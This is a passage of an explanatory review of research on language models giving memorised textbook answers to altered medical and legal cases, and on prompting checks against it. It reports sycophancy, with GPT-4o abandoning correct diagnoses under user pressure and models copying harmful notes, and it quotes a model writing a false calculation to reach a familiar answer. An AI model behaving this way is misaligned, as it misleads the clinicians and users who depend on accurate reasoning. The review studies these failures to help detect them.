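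If the first explanation is right, frequency could matter even if a test of textbook cases shows no effect. Appendicitis and the mailbox rule are both so common in training text that a leading model has probably learned them equally well, and comparing them would therefore show no trend. The test would also need cases that are rare in training text but that the model can still solve.

The larger models in the re-run also kept more of the memorised answers overall, which seems to support Chen and colleagues. But part of the trend has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name any of the books' authors when asked directly, so they had no memorised answer to keep when given a false one. The capitals are better evidence, since every model with at least 1.4 billion weights named at least 85% of them, but the link with size was weaker for capitals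 (a rank correlation of 0.48, against 0.81 for authors).

The wording of a question can matter more than how often the case appears in the training data. Rephrasing the question changed Qwen3-14B's share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that prompts influenced models less when they were about something familiar than when they were about an invented name, but the correlation between a prompt's influence and actual counts in the training text was small.

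*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) found the opposite of what the frequency hypothesis predicts. The study gave five older models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", followed by a sentence in which families feed their cats either fish or cabbages. The more strongly a model associated cats with fish without any scenario, the more strongly it preferred cabbages in the vegetarian scenario. The researchers suggest that facts that appear often in the training data may also appear there often in hypothetical contexts.

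But most of these models were probably responding to the word "vegetarians". When the second sentence began "In reality", the right answer became fish, yet GPT-2 still chose cabbages in 52% of cases, compared with 54% before. Only GPT-3's rate changed much, falling from 71% to 28%. "Vegetarians" suggests "cabbages", but the removal of the caecum doesn't suggest Meckel's diverticulitis, so a model that answers the question about cats correctly may still get the patient's diagnosis wrong.

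### Where in the model the old answer comes from

Researchers can look inside open models to see what produces a memorised answer. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B pushed the model towards a country's real capital rather than the false one in the prompt. One head consistently pushed it towards the real capital. When they multiplied that head's contribution by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the real capital only 4%.

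This shows that one attention head can be responsible for much of the recall in a small model, but not why it has a stronger effect for frequent countries. The head seems to promote geographical information, so there is no reason to expect it to affect diagnoses, and the researchers warn that the method may not work for other tasks. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, later work found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. In Fouilhé and colleagues' own tests, the preference for one answer or the other became clear only in the second half of the layers in every model family.

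The method could help separate recall from other causes of error in altered cases. A tester could find attention heads in an open medical model that favour the textbook diagnosis, weaken them, and check whether the model then uses the decisive fact and still answers the control cases correctly.

### Four other explanations

Something other than frequency could also cause the error. The table lists four rival explanations, each with an experiment to distinguish it from the frequency hypothesis. Every experiment requires both frequent and rare textbook cases that the model can solve.

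| Rival explanation | Experiment | Result that supports frequency | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes the change for a mistake | Confirm that the facts are correct and give a reason for the change | The trap rate is still higher for frequent cases | The trap rate falls sharply for all cases |
| The model overlooks the changed fact | Put the same fact in the same place in frequent and rare cases | The model overlooks it mainly in frequent cases | It overlooks it equally often in both |
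| The model doesn't know the rule for the new situation | Ask for the rule without a vignette, and keep only the cases where the model knows it | The error remains and is more common in frequent cases | The error largely disappears |
| Exam-style training rewards quick recognition | Test the same model before and after that training | The link with frequency exists before the training | Remembered answers become common only after it |

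Models may give the textbook answer because they take the change for a mistake. *Recitation over Reasoning* found that assuring models the altered problems were correct helped only a little. That result counts against this explanation, but the paper didn't compare famous problems with obscure ones. A model can only suspect a typo if it recognises the original, so this explanation also depends on familiarity. If confirming the facts removed the errors on famous cases but hardly affected the rest, frequency would still be the underlying cause, and it would produce the errors by leading models to assume a typo.

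Giving a reason for the change may work better than a bare assurance. In the appendicitis case, the car accident already serves as a reason. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it, all 31 models used the claim more often, with a median gain of 19 points. But a longer passage also makes the fact more prominent, so a gain could equally mean that the model had overlooked the fact before.

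Wu and colleagues tested whether models had noticed a changed condition by giving them a much simpler task that depends on it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. For drawings that GPT-4 had to rotate or turn upside down, they also asked for a line at the top of the picture. In the published examples, GPT-4 placed the line correctly but often left the drawn object, such as a house or a penguin, upright, so it had understood the instruction but not applied it to the main task.

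For a vignette, the tester could ask in a separate conversation which organs the surgeons removed. A wrong answer shows that the model misread the vignette, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it read the vignette correctly, because the question directs it to a fact it may still overlook when it makes a diagnosis.

A test of frequency also has to keep the decisive fact in the same place in every question. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated prose between a false claim and the question, Pythia-2.8B's use of the claim rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of insertion lowered it by as much as 39 points. If the decisive fact came early in the frequent cases and late in the rare ones, a tester could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of frequency.

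A model may also give the textbook answer because it doesn't know the rule that applies to the altered question. Kandpal and colleagues' results make this explanation likely for rare exceptions. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, conclude from a review of earlier work that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average. Not knowing the rule would also be an effect of frequency, but it would come from how rare the new answer is rather than how common the textbook case is. Separating these two effects requires four groups of cases that combine a frequent or rare textbook answer with a frequent or rare exception. If only the rarity of the exception matters, models need to learn more exceptions, and the pull of the textbook answer isn't the problem.

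*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers a more general version of this explanation, arguing that models learn only from questions about the world as it is, so they never learn how the answer would change under a different premise. This is probably too strong for the professions, since law casebooks consist largely of changed hypotheticals and medical textbooks list contraindications, but such passages are surely rarer than the ordinary cases.

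*Beyond Accuracy* tested whether models could flip the answer to a medical question with a minimal edit. A model that can't do this may not have learned where the boundary between the two answers lies. The medical model MedGemma succeeded in 62% to 68% of its attempts, depending on the question's difficulty. The implied rate for the other five models is only about 17%. Medical training may have taught MedGemma where the boundaries are. But writing a decisive edit is harder than recognising one, and MedGemma-27B still had a high trap rate on MedEinst, so learning the boundaries may not prevent the error.

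After learning from general text, most models are trained further on questions with known answers, where jumping to the usual answer will often earn credit. Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training alone can have large effects. Among the Ministral-3 models, the version trained to follow instructions kept the real capital 41 points more often than the base model, while the version trained for reasoning kept it 14 points less often. All three started from the same training text, so how often cases appear in that text can't explain the difference. However, the further training wasn't specifically exam practice, and in Qwen3 further training lowered the share of memorised answers by 10 points.

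Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on worked mathematics problems and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. The two versions scored almost the same on a standard test of similar problems (75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten). On six less similar collections, the ten-pass version averaged 58.1%, compared with 60.2% for the three-pass version, and its accuracy also fell more when a harmless opening sentence preceded the solution. These differences are small, and none of the problems had been altered in a way that changed the answer. The extra passes also increased how often the model saw each problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exam-style training from that of frequency. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model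 on questions and answers and another on the same material written as ordinary prose, with equal repetition.

### Counting professional cases

Nobody seems to have compared trap rates with how often particular medical, legal or financial cases appear in training text. In the closest study, Jia and colleagues found that models understood a clinical abbreviation better when it appeared more often in their training text. But they tested unaltered notes, so their result concerns what models know, not their tendency to give a familiar answer. MedEinst reports results for individual diseases, but Chen and colleagues didn't count how often any disease appears in training text.

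Such a study is feasible with open models. To estimate how often an abbreviation has its clinical meaning, Jia and colleagues counted the documents that contained both the abbreviation and its full form, had GPT-4o check up to 500 of them, and scaled the total accordingly. A tester could do the same for documents that contain both the main features of a textbook case and its answer. The check is important because Kandpal and colleagues, who used a simpler search, inspected 300 documents it had marked as relevant and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

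Frequent and rare cases also differ in difficulty. One way to control for this is to edit each pair of look-alike diseases in both directions, so that a case of pneumothorax becomes a pulmonary embolism and a separate case of pulmonary embolism becomes a pneumothorax. The model needs the same knowledge to tell the two diseases apart in either direction. If frequency causes the error, the trap rate should be higher when the original answer is the more common one in the training text, and across many pairs the gap should grow with the difference in how often the two diseases appear.

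Counts can only show a correlation. To test for causation, a researcher could invent a disease, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues invented statutes, and write differently worded cases of it. The researcher would then train copies of a small open model on 10, 100 or 1,000 of these cases, plus the same few texts stating a fact that rules the disease out. Suppose all the copies answer correctly when asked directly about that fact, but the copies trained on more cases are more likely to diagnose the disease in an altered vignette that includes it. Frequency would then be the cause, at least in a small model that learned about the disease late in its training.

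## Recognising the error in a single answer and prompting against it

Somebody who asks a model about one patient or one contract has only the answer and its explanation to judge by, not a trap rate. The explanation can show that the model overlooked the decisive fact, but it can't prove that the model used that fact.

### Missing, dropped or explained away

Take the man with pain on the lower right side who lost his caecum and appendix after a car accident. A model that wrongly diagnoses appendicitis could justify it in three ways (the wording is invented):

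- It leaves the operation out: "A young man with migrating pain and a mild fever most likely has appendicitis."
- It mentions the operation and then ignores it: "He has had part of his colon removed. The migrating pain is typical of appendicitis."
- It explains the operation away: "Surgeons often leave some of the appendix behind, so appendicitis remains the best diagnosis."

Chen and colleagues call these errors blindness (the model ignores the decisive finding), underthinking (it mentions the finding but drops it) and overthinking (it explains the finding away). They report that over 35% of GPT-5's errors were blindness, and that "among cases where key symptoms are acknowledged", 43% were underthinking and 22% overthinking. All three figures are probably shares of all errors, because 35, 43 and 22 add up to 100, and the quoted wording, taken literally, would leave about a third of the acknowledged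 cases without a label. The paper's appendix gives no percentages or counts to confirm this. On either reading, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in most of its errors, and dropped it about twice as often as it explained it away.

*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose answer was 20 originally and −1 after rewriting. The model correctly worked out −1, then rejected this because a number of feet can't be negative and wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. That subtraction gives 99, so the 20 presumably came from the original problem. An extra step after a finished calculation is a good reason to distrust an answer, especially if the step ends on a familiar number.

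In longer exchanges, a model may keep its first diagnosis as contrary findings accumulate. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* describes a model that kept diagnosing an infection through three rounds of new information and never recognised that the patient's bone marrow disorder had returned. Another model, told that its previous attempt was "partially correct", reasoned that the diagnosis might be right and the treatment plan wrong. Vague feedback can let a model keep its old answer, so it is better to name the finding that the model hasn't explained.

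### DeepSeek-R1's seven wrong answers

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 100 ordinary MedQA questions. The model got 93 right, and a medical professional on the team reviewed the seven errors.

The reasoning behind wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, against 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest putting more trust in answers with under 5,000 characters of reasoning. But judging by the published averages and spreads, roughly 20 of the 93 right answers probably exceeded that length, so most answers with long reasoning would still be right. Length may also just reflect how hard the question was.

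In four of the seven cases, the model identified the condition correctly but chose the wrong next step. For example, it chose surgery for a blocked leg artery and skipped the blood thinner that should come first.

In two of these four errors, DeepSeek-R1 made an exception where the ordinary rule still applied, which is nearly the opposite of repeating a remembered answer. The usual treatment for porphyria cutanea tarda, a skin disease linked to excess iron, is to draw blood regularly. The model chose the alternative drug because the patient's iron reading was normal, though drawing blood also works in such patients. It also chose heart surgery for a stable five-week-old baby because it wrongly treated the baby as too old for the usual drug. A prompt that pushes a model to look for exceptions could therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

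In their summary table, Moëll and colleagues attribute only one error to anchoring. A three-week-old baby was vomiting bile, and the model answered duodenal atresia, a bowel blockage present from birth. The late onset and normal prenatal scans pointed instead to a ring of pancreas around the bowel. But according to the paper's notes, the model initially ruled out atresia and reached the right option in its reasoning before giving the wrong letter. This looks more like a slip between the reasoning and the answer than like anchoring, and anyone who read only the letter would have missed it.

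When the team asked ChatGPT-4o to reason before answering, it got six of the same seven questions right. Asking a second model is an easy check, but this result exaggerates its value because the team picked questions that DeepSeek-R1 had failed and didn't test whether DeepSeek-R1 would have got some of them right on a second try.

### Stating the unusual fact first

The easiest remedy is to open with the fact that makes the case unusual, for example "Surgeons removed this patient's caecum and appendix eight years ago." The evidence that this helps is indirect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), the medical model MedGemma kept 97% of its accuracy when the researchers cut the end of a supplied text, but did worse than with no text when they cut the beginning. This may only be because those texts put their main point first. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments with false claims,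 moving the claim further from the question helped some models and hurt others.

There is better evidence that the wording of the fact matters. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold the same clinical facts in different voices to 12 open models. In one dementia case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia from a version in what the paper calls a cultural voice. Larger models were more accurate but showed no sign of being less affected by the wording. It is therefore safer to write "right half of the colon removed, including the appendix" in a prompt than to repeat the patient's "they took out some of my gut".

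Users should also leave out their own suspected answer at first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's notes. When the notes lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists less often than they did without notes, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by almost 30 points for GPT-4o. With an expert's notes, they included it 20.4 points more often, though some of that gain came from copying.

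Lopez and colleagues then put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the misleading notes. GPT-5's score, which had fallen from 75.5% to 65.1%, recovered. But the sentence barely helped GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash rank the right diagnosis first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked it first more often with the sentence (43.0%) than without it (35.9%), but still less often than when there were no notes. For models that agree easily, the researchers recommend asking for the model's view before sharing one's own.

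### Asking for the rule and its exceptions

Before asking whether Ana and Ben have a contract, the user can ask, "When does a posted acceptance not take effect on posting?" If the model knows the exception, this question brings it into the conversation before the model gives a verdict. The user can then ask which of the listed exceptions applies and which sentence of the case triggers it. This guards against the kind of mistake DeepSeek-R1 made with the baby's heart.

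Supplying the rule in the prompt works better than relying on the model's memory. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, models had to match patients to the right scenario in a medical guideline. Adding the guideline's entry rules to the prompt raised agreement with the reference from 38.3% to 59.5%. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and repeated sampling brought no consistent further gain. A program that applied the rules reached 79.9%, so rules that a program can check, such as metformin's kidney limit, are better left to one.

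Standard prompting advice can also make answers worse. Asking MedGemma to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7%, and adding solved examples lowered it by 11.9%. Examples helped a great deal with the airline baggage rules in *DeonticBench*, probably because the models had to learn a procedure. For altered problems, *MATH-Perturb* found that showing a model the original problem with its solution can hurt performance, while *Recitation over Reasoning* reports a slight improvement from showing other altered problems.

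### Asking what would rule the answer out

Once the model has answered, the user can ask, "Which finding would rule this out, and does the case contain it?" *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* similarly recommends that clinicians look for evidence against their leading diagnosis. A structured review of the findings improved residents' diagnoses. Tests of general warnings to models have been less encouraging.

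In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B repeatedly estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When the model saw its own previous estimate, its new one was worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. They tried two prompts to counter this. One told the model to assess the current findings before the old estimate, and the other warned that the old estimate might be wrong or outdated. Both reduced the old estimate's influence by less than 1.5 percentage points. The first barely changed the average error, and the second slightly increased it.

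This is weak evidence about leading models. Qwen3-8B is small, and it predicted ventilation barely better than chance, so there was little accuracy for a prompt to recover. The anchor was also a number in the prompt rather than a textbook case learned in training. But one would expect this result if a warning against anchoring doesn't identify the finding the model has neglected.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, got a similar result with six models from 2024. A simulated patient, convinced of a wrong diagnosis, described 1,273 MedQA cases over three rounds of conversation. Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points compared with an unbiased patient. They tried prompting the models to look for bias in the patient's account, to consider all relevant aspects, or to separate facts from opinions before deciding, but the gains were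 limited and inconsistent.

Handing the transcript to o1-mini for the final diagnosis worked much better, with gains of about 10 to 39 points for most models. Zuo and colleagues credit separating the conversation from the diagnosis. But o1-mini is a reasoning model and the six others are not, so the gain may come mostly from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. Giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that held the conversation would show how much the separation contributes.

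All of these prompt experiments used medical cases, and none used pairs with a decisive change. They show that it is hard to stop a model from following a suggestion in its prompt by adding instructions, but they don't measure how asking about excluding findings would affect the answers in the cases of Ana's letter and the man without an appendix.

The question should also stay neutral. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct one 97% of the time. It also switched to the right diagnosis every time they argued for that, so its agreement was not evidence that a diagnosis was right. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time. With such a model, starting a new conversation is probably more useful than arguing.

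### A system that runs the checks itself

Chen and colleagues built a system called ECR-Agent that puts similar questions to Qwen3-32B automatically:

1. The model lists up to five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. It searches medical databases for findings that separate the candidates, and notes which ones support or contradict each diagnosis.
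3. For each candidate, it asks what else the patient should have if the diagnosis were right. It rereads the case for anything missing and counts what it can't find against the candidate.
4. It scores each candidate by its matches minus its conflicts and missing findings, then decides with the help of its first impression and similar solved cases.

The full system had also practised on 853 cases. GPT-5 corrected the system's wrong diagnoses for up to three rounds, and the system stored the reasoning that led to the right ones. The table shows the effect of each part. The last three columns are shares of the solved controls, and all figures are percentages.

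| Version | Controls solved | Remembered answer (trap rate) | Right answer | Another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| With the four steps | 55 | 38 | 36 | 26 |
| With the steps and practice | 69 | 34 | 35 | 31 |

The trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%, and the system solved far more controls. The four steps account for about half of each improvement. Practice lowered the trap rate further but didn't raise the share of right answers on altered cases, because the system named a third disease more often instead. When it solved the control, it still got the altered case wrong about two-thirds of the time.

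Some of the gain from practice may not carry over to other cases. The 853 cases came from the same pipeline as the test and covered the same diseases, so the system could learn how each disease is described in that collection. Testing the system on MamaBench, whose cases clinicians wrote, would show how much it learned about diagnosis in general.

A user can imitate the second and third steps by hand. Having several copies of a model debate the case seems less promising, because the two multi-agent systems that Chen and colleagues ran on Qwen3-32B solved fewer controls than the model alone.

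### Running the case with and without the fact

A user can make a control case for a real patient by deleting or reversing the unusual fact, as with the eGFR in the metformin example, and then asking the question again. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, it has either missed the fact or dismissed it.

A changed answer is encouraging, but it may still be wrong. When GPT-5 changed its diagnosis on MedEinst, the new diagnosis was wrong about 40% of the time.

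The two versions are better asked in separate conversations, because an earlier estimate in the prompt can shift the new one. When Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's findings the same and raised only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-8B's new estimate rose by 26 points.

Each version should also be run several times. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. Without this filter, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions in a clinician's misleading notes, and with it they repeated 5.3%. The filter kept 73% of an expert's helpful suggestions. But a majority vote can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time, and falling back on a well-learned textbook answer is likely to be such an error.

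This method requires the user to know which fact might matter. One way around this is to have the model list everything unusual about the case, then delete those details one at a time and rerun the question. A case with ten unusual details needs at least ten extra runs, which is easy to automate but tedious for a doctor to do by hand.

### Having a professional check the deciding fact

Checking one fact is much quicker than checking a whole diagnosis. The professional needs to establish whether the fact is true and whether it has the effect described in the model's answer. For the man with abdominal pain, the professional can check the surgeon's report to see what was removed. For Ana and Ben, they can check the last line of Ana's letter, and for the option holder, the ex-dividend date.

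This check is still needed when the explanation is tidy. In the case of the young smoker with an old blood clot, ECR-Agent reached the intended diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, but its published table of evidence is flawed. In the table, the lack of a scan counts against a collapsed lung but not against an embolism, which a doctor would also confirm with a scan. The table also lists a history of collapsed lung, along with the family history, as matching the patient, although the edit had removed his own history of it.

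The experiments on residents showed that professionals can make the same error as the model, so the checker should be someone who knows the exception. It is probably also safer to ask them "Does this man still have an appendix?" before showing them the model's answer.
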